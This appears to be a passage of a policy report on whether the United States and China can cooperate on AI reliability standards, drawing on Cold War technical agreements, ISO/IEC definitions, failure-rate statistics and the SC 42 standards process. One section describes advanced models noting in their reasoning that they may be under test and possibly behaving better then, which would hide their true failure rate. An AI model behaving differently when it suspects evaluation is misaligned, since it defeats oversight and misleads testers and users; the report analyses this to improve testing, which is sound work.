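The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common rules for flights between countries. The Soviet Union stayed out when other countries founded it in 1944 and joined in November 1970, without being prompted by an accident. Its airline, Aeroflot, already flew to Montreal and New York, and an airline that crosses borders needs radio procedures, charts and safety certificates that foreign airports accept. Members routinely exchange this information. A country may deviate from a standard if it notifies the others, and foreign pilots and controllers soon notice any deviation it hasn't reported.

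In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union recovered and concealed the flight recorders, and Russia released them only after the Soviet state collapsed. Membership of ICAO did not make Moscow share the most important evidence about an accident in which it was at fault. Yet the Soviet Union remained a member, and in 1984 it joined other members in adopting a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The next year it agreed with the United States and Japan to link their air traffic control centres around the North Pacific.

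American and Chinese regulators have had airworthiness agreements since 1991, which let each rely on some of the other's checks when approving aircraft and parts. Boeing wanted to sell aircraft in China, and China wanted to build its own and sell them abroad. The agreements do not bind either regulator to the other's judgement. American officials spent years observing how China certified its first regional jet, the ARJ21, but did not certify it themselves. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the model two days before the United States did.

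Technical contact continued as relations worsened. When a Chinese airliner crashed in March 2022, American investigators helped recover data from its cockpit voice recorder at their laboratory in Washington. The aircraft trade was less protected from political disputes. In the trade war of 2025, China told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing deliveries, and the United States suspended exports of some engine technology to the Chinese manufacturer COMAC, though both measures were short-lived.

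The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that China had achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, which he called puzzling. Foreign help is one possible explanation. Others include strict domestic regulation and a fleet of mostly new aircraft, so the record alone doesn't show how much cooperation contributed.

### A docking and two explosions

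Apollo-Soyuz and the Joint Verification Experiment were practical demonstrations with fixed deadlines. Engineers from NASA and its Soviet counterpart began discussing a common docking system in October 1970, six months after an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon. If their spacecraft could dock, either country could rescue the other's crew. The two countries' leaders took up the plan at the same 1972 summit that produced the naval agreement, and an Apollo and a Soyuz docked in orbit in July 1975.

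Earlier docking systems had a probe on one craft and a matching cone on the other, so two craft with the same half could not join. The system designed for the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission had identical halves, and either could play the active role in docking. Each country built its own mechanism to a shared specification for the parts that had to fit together. NASA needed to know that its astronauts would be safe inside a Soyuz, though it did not need the spacecraft's full design, so Soviet engineers had to explain the accident that had killed three cosmonauts aboard Soyuz 11 in 1971. Both sides tested the hardware together before the flight, and the docking itself left little room for dispute about whether they had met the specification.

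The partnership did not outlast détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s. A planned joint mission with the American space shuttle never took place, and President Reagan let the space cooperation agreement lapse in 1982, after the Polish government imposed martial law. But a later version of the docking mechanism joined American shuttles to the Russian space station Mir from 1995.

The Joint Verification Experiment settled an argument between the United States and the Soviet Union about how to measure underground nuclear tests. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty that limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably broken the limit. American estimates of Soviet explosions relied on distant seismic readings, which depend on the rock at the test site. The United States wanted to place a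 cable in the ground beside the bomb instead. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic methods.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both sides used hydrodynamic and seismic methods, so they could compare results. In 1990 they signed a new verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It set rules for on-site measurement and allowed equipment that filtered out signals that might reveal a bomb's design. The treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union dissolved a year later, and both countries had stopped testing by the end of 1992, so the protocol never faced a serious crisis.

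Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the United States and China draw on this experiment to verify promises about AI, probably by tracking the use of computing power. The comparison works better for computing power than for reliability. An explosion has one yield, which both teams can measure at the same moment, but an AI agent's failure rate depends on the tasks its testers choose, so two honest teams using different tasks would get different results.

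### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed account of the accident. They mainly blamed the operators, and the experts largely accepted this. In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised the conclusion and gave much more weight to faults in the reactor's design, some of which Soviet specialists had known about before the accident. A government can therefore share a great deal about a failure but leave out what its partners most need to know.

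Three years after the Chernobyl accident, companies that run nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow. Their motive was partly commercial, since another accident like it could turn voters in every country against nuclear power. Members report faults to one another and send teams of engineers to review one another's plants. The association keeps its reviews confidential, which makes managers more willing to discuss weaknesses but prevents the public from judging whether they fix them. The association survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, and Russian and Western operators both remained members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

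Cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear specialists has depended on their governments. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt largely with security against nuclear terrorism. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a centre near Beijing for training and for testing nuclear security equipment, and they opened it in 2016. NTI (2026) reported that strategic competition had since derailed official engagement, though the centre hosted private experts from both countries in July 2026. Pan, writing for the American Foreign Service Association, argues that steady engagement on nuclear technology benefited both countries, and points to the American-designed Westinghouse reactors now running in China. Unlike the security centre, those reactors did not need goodwill between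 the governments to keep running, because China had bought them and wanted the electricity.

### The WAPI dispute

Countries that share a technical problem do not always agree on a common standard. By 2003 the industry knew that Wi-Fi's original security system was easy to break. The IEEE, an engineering body based in the United States, was preparing a replacement, but China announced its own, called WAPI, and said that wireless equipment sold in China would have to use it. WAPI relied on a secret encryption method that the government had given only to a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with those companies, some of them competitors, and show them technical details of their products.

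American companies objected, and in March 2004 three members of President George W. Bush's cabinet wrote to Beijing to protest. The following month, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. It then proposed WAPI as an international standard, but members of the international standards bodies chose the IEEE's system in 2006, and Chinese officials accused its backers of unfair conduct. From 2009 China approved Wi-Fi phones that also supported WAPI, so manufacturers built both systems into phones for the Chinese market.

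WAPI is only a partial counterpart to the other cases because it was a national requirement that met resistance, not a joint project that broke down. But it began with a real weakness in a civilian product, as many supporters hope cooperation on AI reliability will. The shared flaw gave each side a reason to want better security and a chance to make its own solution the one everyone had to buy.

### Which conditions AI meets

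Five conditions might explain why some of these efforts did better than others: a visible accident, a stable technology, a measurable result, little secret information and commercial need.

| Case | Visible accident | Stable technology | Measurable result | Little secret content | Commercial need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Strong |
| Incidents at sea | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | None |
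| Permissive action links | No | Only at first | No | Only the basic idea | None |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | None |
| Joint Verification Experiment | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Nuclear operators | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Strong |
| WAPI | No | No | Yes | No | Strong, but opposed |

Success was most closely associated with stable technology. Engineers could spend years on a docking system because nobody was going to replace the spacecraft in the meantime, and a navy could raise a close pass at the next annual review because the same kinds of ships would meet again. Secrecy mattered less: the Joint Verification Experiment took place at the test sites of two nuclear powers, and careful procedures protected the important secrets. Commercial need helped airlines and nuclear operators cooperate, but it divided the two sides in the WAPI dispute.

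AI clearly does not meet the condition of stability. Companies replace their leading models within months, and an agreed test can be out of date before two governments have approved it. This is less of a problem for rules of conduct. The naval agreement worked without setting a numerical limit because officers met every year to discuss what had happened. A similar review of AI incidents could continue as models changed, and the alert system that Washington and Beijing are exploring is closer to such a review than to a shared test. The naval reviews had the advantage that both navies were present at most of the incidents, whereas an AI failure is often seen only by the company responsible for the system.

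Most of the Cold War agreements on accidents came after people had died or ships had collided. AI meets this condition only partly. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was serious and public, but it did not show people in both countries that they were exposed to the same danger. No AI failure has yet had the effect of Chernobyl, and it would be perverse to wait for one.

AI reliability is measurable for narrow tasks but much less so for agents in open-ended settings. A form for reporting faults reveals little secret information, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing whether a model can help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons may involve sensitive national security information. Companies that export AI have a strong commercial need for shared standards. But American and Chinese exporters also compete for the same markets, and a standard that suits one may burden the other,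 as China's WAPI wireless standard would have done.

Some of the Chinese cases were also easier to negotiate because one country was largely teaching the other, so the two wanted different things from the exchange. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that in the 1970s the United States led in every part of the nuclear field, and that China was a latecomer eager to learn. Early cooperation on airworthiness was also largely one country teaching another. That kind of bargain is no longer available in AI. Brundage and Werner wrote in 2025 that Chinese systems tended to match the best American ones within months. The Soviet Union and the United States did cooperate as near equals, but each usually insisted on getting as much as it gave, which is why the Joint Verification Experiment needed an explosion in each country.

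### Attempts that history forgets

Supporters of AI cooperation chose most of these cases because they succeeded, and people seldom write histories of failed proposals. Comparing only successes can make a condition look more useful than it is. Suppose that six agreements succeeded and all six concerned a stable technology, but so did thirty forgotten attempts that failed. Then only one in six attempts involving a stable technology succeeded. The Tübingen study of East-West relations had the same weakness.

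Nobody has a full list of attempted technical agreements between rivals, so the success rate is unknown. Known failures include the US refusal to share permissive action links with China and Pakistan, the shuttle mission that was planned to follow Apollo-Soyuz but never flew, and the halt to official work at the nuclear security centre near Beijing. Two of these cases involved China, which is a reason for caution about applying the successes with the Soviet Union to China.

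People can also remember disputes more readily than successes. A dispute like the one over WAPI draws in cabinet members and reporters, while two regulators who accept each other's certificates for thirty years attract almost no attention. If Smith is right that the naval talks did well because they got little publicity, other quiet successes may be missing from the record. The cases can therefore show that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology and how they did it, but not how likely a new attempt is to work.

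### Whether détente came first

Most of these agreements came during or after a political thaw, whereas agreements that improved relations between rivals would tend to come before one. The Incidents at Sea talks opened in October 1971, the same week Moscow and Washington announced Nixon's visit, and the leaders approved both the naval agreement and the space mission at the summit. The Joint Verification Experiment followed the 1987 treaty in which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. According to Hecker, scientific cooperation with China followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and nuclear cooperation came after that.

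Historians disagree about whether agreements shaped the relationship between rivals or the reverse. Moss thinks earlier periods of détente began with small steps. He cites Nixon's support for ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only months after Soviet tanks crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, as a sign to Moscow that Nixon was serious. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees Cold War arms control as one tool in the superpowers' broader strategy to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might lead to war. On that view, leaders first decided what kind of relationship they wanted and then chose agreements that served it.

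The dates of the naval talks partly fit both explanations. The United States made its proposal in 1968, well before the summit, so the collisions alone were enough to make one side want rules. The Soviets took more than two and a half years to accept. Permissive action links are the clearest exception to the general order if the Americans did share the idea in the early 1960s, when the two countries had recently come close to nuclear war over Cuba. However, sharing the idea would have required a decision by only one government.

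Agreements seem to depend less on good relations once they are in place. The naval reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union stayed in ICAO after it shot down the Korean airliner. In both cases officials had a routine to follow, and they would have had to decide to stop it. The space partnership had no routine after its one flight, and it lapsed.

Evidence that technical agreements lead to larger ones is weaker. The Joint Verification Experiment helped bring a stalled treaty into force, but the leaders had organised it for that purpose. The naval agreement was extended in 1973 to protect civilian ships from simulated attacks, and the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1989) later applied the same approach to the two countries' armed forces in general. That second extension came seventeen years after the original agreement, and after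 Gorbachev had already transformed relations with the United States.

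## How reliability and robustness are defined and tested

The argument's second premise is that experts can define and measure reliability, which they must do before two governments can share a test for it. Experts can do both fairly well for a system with one narrow task, such as labelling photographs. For general-purpose models and the agents that companies build from them, experts have usable terms and several informative measurements, but they have not agreed on how reliable a system must be.

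### The international vocabulary

Many of the common terms come from ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations that publish joint AI standards written by experts from member countries. ISO/IEC (2022) issued a vocabulary for AI, standard 22989, partly to help buyers compare the quality of products. It defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an outline for a later standard, uses the same wording. By this definition, a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent but unreliable. The definition does not specify which behaviour is intended, and governments may disagree about that.

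ISO/IEC (2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, trace this wording to a draft of the vocabulary and call it widely accepted. They work at Beihang University in Beijing, so at least some Chinese engineers use the international definition. But a university survey does not show how the Chinese government defines the term, and Siddiqui and colleagues found only moderate overlap between Chinese and American documents on robustness.

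No system performs equally well under all circumstances. ISO/IEC 25059, the quality standard for AI, makes the definition of robustness more practical by replacing "ability" with "degree", so that a system can be more or less robust.

ISO/IEC's documents are also inconsistent about how the two terms relate. Wang and colleagues point out that 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability, while the draft vocabulary and an earlier report on trustworthiness do the reverse. The 2024 outline separates them, stating that a reliability assessment does not show whether an output is correct, safe or robust. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, combines them, describing reliability as following behavioural rules consistently "across varied circumstances".

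If a government promised in an agreement to test for reliability, it would have to test with altered inputs under 25059, but not under the 2024 outline. Negotiators could avoid this ambiguity by listing the tests they want instead of only naming the property.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector if it catches most shoplifters. Two such systems could lose the same amount of accuracy overall in poor lighting, and only one might still be fit for its job.

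### Statistics, proofs and field trials

ISO/IEC's 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The first part, a 2021 report, gives background and sets no requirements. It describes a process in which testers state a goal, plan and run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether the system met the goal. The goal has to be specific, and ISO/IEC gives "robust to inputs unlike the training data" as an example of a bad one, because a network might handle some unfamiliar inputs perfectly and fail completely on others.

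The report sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Statistical methods compare a system's performance on ordinary data with its performance on changed data. ISO/IEC (2025) describes these methods in a draft of the third part, on which voting has since closed. The draft's main example is a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Speech with background noise is used to test the system within its intended domain, the range of inputs it is meant to handle, and Austrian German is used to test it outside that domain.

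Suppose that the system recognises 95 percent of words in ordinary recordings and 91 percent in noisy ones, a drop of four percentage points. Under the draft, the organisation doing the assessment must choose the largest acceptable drop in advance and justify its choice. A laboratory that set the limit at five points would call the system robust, while an equally honest one that set it at three would not, even though both followed the same standard and got the same results.

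A report that gives only the size of the drop can also make a poor system look good. If a second system falls from 70 percent to 68 percent, it is more robust by this measure than the first, although the first performs far better in both conditions.

A system's score also depends on the mix of people in the test data. If a system recognises 90 percent of men's words and 96 percent of women's, it scores 93 percent when men and women speak equally often. If men do 80 percent of the speaking, the same system scores 91.2 percent. American and Chinese testers who each drew on their own country's users could therefore get different results for the same system.

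Engineers use formal methods to try to prove that a network has a certain property. ISO/IEC (2023), the second part of the series, is devoted to these methods and gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "car". Engineers describe the network as a mathematical function and check whether changing any one pixel could change the label. The analysis produces a proof that it could not, a counterexample, or no conclusion. A proof covers changes that no tester thought of trying, but the calculations become difficult for large networks. Engineers must also express the requirement mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that for "give sound medical advice".

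The terminology also needs some correction. ISO/IEC defines sensitivity as how much a network's output varies when its input changes. A note to the definition appears to imply the reverse, because it describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative.

Empirical methods, such as field trials and benchmarks, rely partly on expert judgement. They can reveal problems that an artificial dataset misses, but another team may not be able to reproduce the result. ISO/IEC's 2021 report recommends combining methods, because tests are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee performance and proofs usually depend on approximations.

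### How many clean trials are enough

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of trials in which a system fails. A system that never fails during a test may still fail later, so testers calculate how high its true failure rate could plausibly be.

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers find the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

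p = 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials with no further failure to reach the same conclusion.

The confidence level describes the test rather than the system. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, fewer than one in twenty tests of 30,000 trials would produce no failures.

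Such tests take much more labor when people have to check the answers than when a computer can. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each result, checking 30,000 trials would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a service that carries out a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day on average.

The calculation assumes that each trial is independent of the others and resembles real use. Testing a system on thirty thousand rewordings of one request to book a meeting reveals little about how it handles other requests. The failure rate also counts a spelling mistake the same as a deleted database, unless testers count serious failures separately.

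Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. ISO/IEC's 2024 outline describes a study of self-driving cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. The study counted disengagements, which are occasions when the car gave a warning or the test driver had to take control. A nervous driver takes control more often, so the count partly depends on the driver. One statistical model fit the data from Waymo and Cruise, but Pony AI and Zoox each needed their own.

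The outline measures reliability over time as well as per task. In another of its examples, developers wanted an 85 percent chance that banking software would run for 24 hours without failing. At a constant failure rate, that target allows about one failure every six days. A standard report would therefore have to give the unit along with the number.

### Succeeding every time

A person who gives an agent the same job every day cares less about its average success than about whether it will succeed each time. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of eight attempts is

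0.9⁸ = 0.43

or 43 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed 98.7 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a job with eight steps if an error at any step ruins the result.

Developers can make the same agent look much better by reporting the chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, which is 99.999999 percent. That figure is useful when a computer can pick out the correct attempt, for example by running tests on code, but it is of little use when the agent sends emails or moves money, because the failed attempts have already caused harm. Developers often call this measure pass@k and the chance that every attempt succeeds pass^k, and the two names are easy to confuse.

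Repeated attempts can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. If each task is attempted eight times, the first agent would be expected to succeed on all eight attempts for only 43 percent of tasks, compared with 90 percent for the second. The second is easier to use safely because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

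Real agents probably fall between these two cases, so testers have to repeat each task rather than raise an average to the eighth power. The result still covers only the tasks they chose, and it does not show how bad the failures are or whether the agent reports them.

### A guarantee against small changes

Failure rates and repeated attempts describe how a system behaved in a sample of trials, whereas certified robustness gives a guarantee about every change to an input up to a certain size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019) proved one of the best-known guarantees of this kind.

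Their method starts with a photograph and a program that labels it. The tester makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, and has the program label them all. The most common label becomes the final answer. This answer cannot change if someone alters the original photograph by less than a distance R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

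Suppose σ is 0.5 and the program labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10 percent "speed limit". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change to the image smaller than this can change the most common label from "stop sign" to "speed limit", even if an attacker designs it with full knowledge of the program.

The tester measures a change by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, the limit of 0.64 lets an attacker alter a single value by almost two thirds of the range. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and if the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of less than half of one step on the usual 256-level scale. Brightening the whole photograph by a tenth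 of the range is a change of about 39, which is about sixty times the limit. The guarantee therefore covers subtle tampering but not ordinary changes in lighting, such as when a cloud passes over the sun.

Stronger noise doesn't necessarily increase R. If doubling σ to 1 makes the photographs so hard to read that pA falls to 0.7 and pB rises to 0.3, R falls to about 0.52. The tester also has to estimate both probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the problem of clean trials applies here too. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that pA is at least 0.997, which limits R to about 1.37 at σ = 0.5.

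R also shows only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. A program that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can have a large R.

The method suits images because changing a pixel slightly usually doesn't change what the image shows. Text has no comparable measure of a small change. Changing "now" to "not" alters one letter and can reverse an instruction, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share few letters but make the same request. Researchers have measured how many word substitutions a text classifier can withstand, but someone still has to decide which substitutions preserve the meaning.

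### From image classifiers to agents

ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods requires testers to first describe the system's intended domain. This is manageable for German speech recognition, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will ask it to do. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard suggests that a maximum sentence length could help describe a language system's domain, but nearly everything people write would fall within such a limit.

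Agents are harder to test because each action changes the situation in which they take the next. ISO/IEC uses the term "reachability" for whether an agent can get into a particular state, such as one in which it has deleted a database. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Checking a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years, and real agents have far more than 10 options because they can write any command. The draft acknowledges that statistical tests can miss dangerous sequences and that the probability of the missed ones is hard to estimate. It recommends these tests only when the number of possible outputs is small enough.

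A general-purpose model is easier to test when it has a particular job. ISO/IEC's 2024 outline describes an agent that uses a language model to schedule meetings from people's emails and calendars. Testers can list the ways it might fail, such as double-booking someone or inviting the wrong people, and count how often each happens. The company that deploys the agent can often do this better than the company that trained the model. American and Chinese experts may therefore make more progress on tests for scheduling agents or medical assistants than on a single test for all models.

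A good test result may no longer hold after a system changes. The outline also describes a product that automatically uses the newest version of a language model. The newer models are generally better, but some updates have changed the format of their answers and broken the product. The draft on statistical methods warns that moving a network to different hardware, or making its calculations less precise, can also affect its robustness. American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and companies often compress such models to run them more cheaply. A Chinese developer's test results might not apply to the compressed version.

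Engineers can avoid some of these problems by testing a simpler safeguard around the model. If the software prevents an agent from deleting a live database without a person's approval, testers can check that rule by ordinary methods, however unpredictable the agent is. Such safeguards work only when a simple program can recognise the dangerous action, and a command to delete a database is much easier to recognise than a false statement about a drug.

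### Models that guess

Outside testers can measure differences between general-purpose models. The independent firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that records how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

Such a comparison helps a hospital or a bank choose a model, and it requires no agreement on how much guessing is too much. The test is good evidence that experts can measure at least one important part of reliability in general-purpose models.

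The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than declining to answer, when it does not know the answer. The name is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose that one model knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100, guesses wrongly on six and declines to answer four. Its rate is 60 percent. Another model knows 50, guesses wrongly on six and declines to answer 44, so its rate is 12 percent. The first model's rate is five times as high, but users of both see the same number of false statements.

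Which model is more reliable depends on the job. A doctor may prefer a model that gives no answer rather than a doubtful answer, while someone thinking up names for a shop loses little from a bad guess. A single pass mark would suit at most one of these users, but a standard could serve both by requiring developers to publish the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, together with the effort setting.

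### Models that suspect a test

All of these measurements depend on a system behaving in a test as it would in use. But AI companies and outside testers have found that some advanced models write, in their reasoning before answering, that they may be in a test.

A model can remark that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, so the remark does not by itself show that the model has hidden anything. But if a model did behave better in trials it classified as possible tests, testing could understate its failure rate. Suppose it classifies 96 percent of trials this way and never fails in those, but fails in 1 percent of the rest. In 1,000 trials, the rest would number about 40, and the model would have a 67 percent chance of getting through all of them without a failure. If it did, the testers would conclude that its failure rate was below 0.3 percent, while users whose requests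 never looked like tests would experience a rate of 1 percent. Running more trials would help only if enough of them looked real.

Models' ability to recognise tests is probably a bigger problem for tests of alignment and misuse than for tests of ordinary reliability. A model that recognises a likely test can avoid harmful behaviour, but it cannot supply facts it lacks. This slightly favours the proposal to begin with reliability. The advantage is only partial, because a model might still check its work more carefully when it recognises a likely test.

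Records of real use avoid the problem because they capture failures where they happen. ISO/IEC's draft already calls for organisations to collect data regularly from systems in operation and to repeat their assessments. As with incident reports, though, a government would have to trust its rival's companies to disclose these records fully.

### What a standard could contain now

Terms are the easiest part to agree on because American and Chinese experts can already start from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. They would need to agree on how reliability relates to robustness and add terms for newer systems. ISO/IEC has circulated a draft amendment on generative AI (ISO/IEC, 2025) and is revising its quality standard. Access is a lesser obstacle. Tamponi and colleagues note that the standards are not freely available because of copyright, so many researchers use their own definitions.

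A common reporting format is also feasible. It would record the system's version and settings, the source of the tasks, the definition of failure, the number of trials, and the number and severity of failures. The format does not require solving the deeper problems of measurement, and it would help show why two laboratories got different results.

Test procedures are ready for many narrow systems and partly ready for agents with defined jobs. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness, and ISO/IEC (2025) prepared a broader overview of AI testing techniques for publication in August 2025. Reliability standards are further behind, because the project to standardise reliability assessment had an outline in August 2024 but reached the working-draft stage only in May 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

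Pass marks for general-purpose systems are not ready. The European Union has a stronger reason than the United States and China to set them, because its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. Yet Tamponi and colleagues found that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds and leaves the technical detail to later standards. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding robustness guide for companies to use while they wait for a European standard. The Act lacks thresholds partly because lawmakers chose to write one law for very different products, so regulators may still be able to set a threshold for a specific product, such as a medical scanner. Tamponi and colleagues recommend common standards for principles and terms, with separate ones for particular fields.

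The United States and China could use the same tests without agreeing on a pass mark. Suppose a laboratory reports two serious failures in 30,000 independent trials, which puts the failure rate below about 2 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. Based on the same report, a regulator that accepts up to 1 failure in 1,000 could approve the system, and one that accepts no more than 1 in 10,000 could reject it.

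## Standards bodies and who takes part in them

American and Chinese regulators can use the same test report only if somebody has first settled what goes into it. The argument's third premise is that both countries take part in bodies that could do this work. The strongest candidate is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology standards. SC 42 produced the vocabulary and the robustness standards that experts in both countries already use. But much of the newest work on testing advanced models happens elsewhere, often in groups that exclude China.

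### How SC 42 makes a standard

Countries take part in SC 42 through their national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which casts the US vote, is a private non-profit organisation that takes advice from a committee made up mostly of companies. The Standardization Administration of China, which casts China's vote, is a government agency. Participating members must vote on drafts, while observers mainly follow the work and comment.

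A standard usually begins with a proposal from a national body. Participating members vote on it for up to twelve weeks. It passes if two thirds of those voting approve and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five countries promise to send experts. The United States and China would therefore need at least three other countries to promise experts before they could start a project there.

The subcommittee then gives the project to a working group, where experts nominated by the national bodies write a draft. The experts take part as individuals rather than as delegates, and the convener seeks consensus instead of counting votes. Under ISO's rules, consensus means that no important interested party keeps opposing a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees. The national bodies comment on the draft, and the working group must address each comment.

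Members then vote on the draft in a formal twelve-week ballot. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. If the working group makes technical changes after the ballot, members vote again on a final text that they can only accept or reject. ISO and the IEC then publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

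If 31 participating members vote and nobody else does, two thirds is 21 votes. But eight votes against would be more than the one quarter allowed, so the draft needs 24 in favour. The United States or China would need seven allies to block it.

SC 42's standards are voluntary, which makes it easier for members to agree on them. But it also means SC 42 could publish a complete set of reliability standards without changing what either government requires.

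### American and Chinese roles

JTC 1 set up SC 42 in 2017 at a meeting in Vladivostok, and the subcommittee first met in Beijing the following April. An early SC 42 membership list shows 22 participating countries, including the United States, China and Russia. By December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers.

Americans hold more of the senior posts in SC 42. ANSI provides the secretariat, which circulates documents and runs the ballots. An American, Wael William Diab, has chaired SC 42 from the start, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. ISO's rules require the chair and the secretariat to set aside national interests. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists one American and one Chinese convener among the five main working groups. The American leads the group on data, and the Chinese convener leads the group on computational approaches, whose projects include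 a reference design for knowledge engineering.

Neither the United States nor China leads the standards work closest to reliability. Most of it began in the working group on trustworthiness, which has an Irish convener. A French editor was responsible for the first two robustness documents, and a British editor for the quality standard, 25059. This could help the two rivals cooperate, because each may find it easier to accept a text from a French editor than from the other. It also limits what a deal between them could achieve, since their experts would still have to persuade those from other countries.

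*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 resolutions from a meeting near Versailles, which passed unanimously unless it states otherwise. Many resolutions at such meetings are procedural, such as setting up a joint working group with another committee. Unanimity on these is evidence that the subcommittee still functions in a period of rivalry, but it doesn't show that members could agree on a disputed test.

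### Projects on robustness and functional safety

SC 42 works slowly. In October 2019 it agreed to hold the opening vote on a standard on formal methods for testing robustness, which ISO and the IEC published in 2023. In April 2023 it agreed to hold the opening vote on the part on statistical methods, and members were voting on a full draft in 2025.

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, works slowly, which does less harm to vocabularies and statistical methods than to benchmarks. A method for calculating failure rates will still apply to next year's models, but a set of test questions can become too easy before the first ballot on it closes. SC 42 is therefore better suited to standardising how to report test results than to choosing the tests.

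One of SC 42's more promising subjects is functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its controls working properly. A common example is a sensor that stops a press when a worker's hand gets too close. In April 2020 SC 42 approved a project on using AI as part of such controls, using ordinary controls to keep AI-run equipment safe, and using AI to design the controls. The project produced a technical report, published in January 2024, which gives information but sets no requirements. By then SC 42 had agreed to a vote on a document with requirements, which it planned to write with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, the main industrial standard on functional safety.

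Ordinary controls for keeping AI safe also include simple safeguards around agents, such as requiring human approval. American and Chinese engineers can start from the same standard, IEC 61508, when specifying these safeguards, because China has adopted it as a national standard without changing its content.

### IEEE and ITU-T

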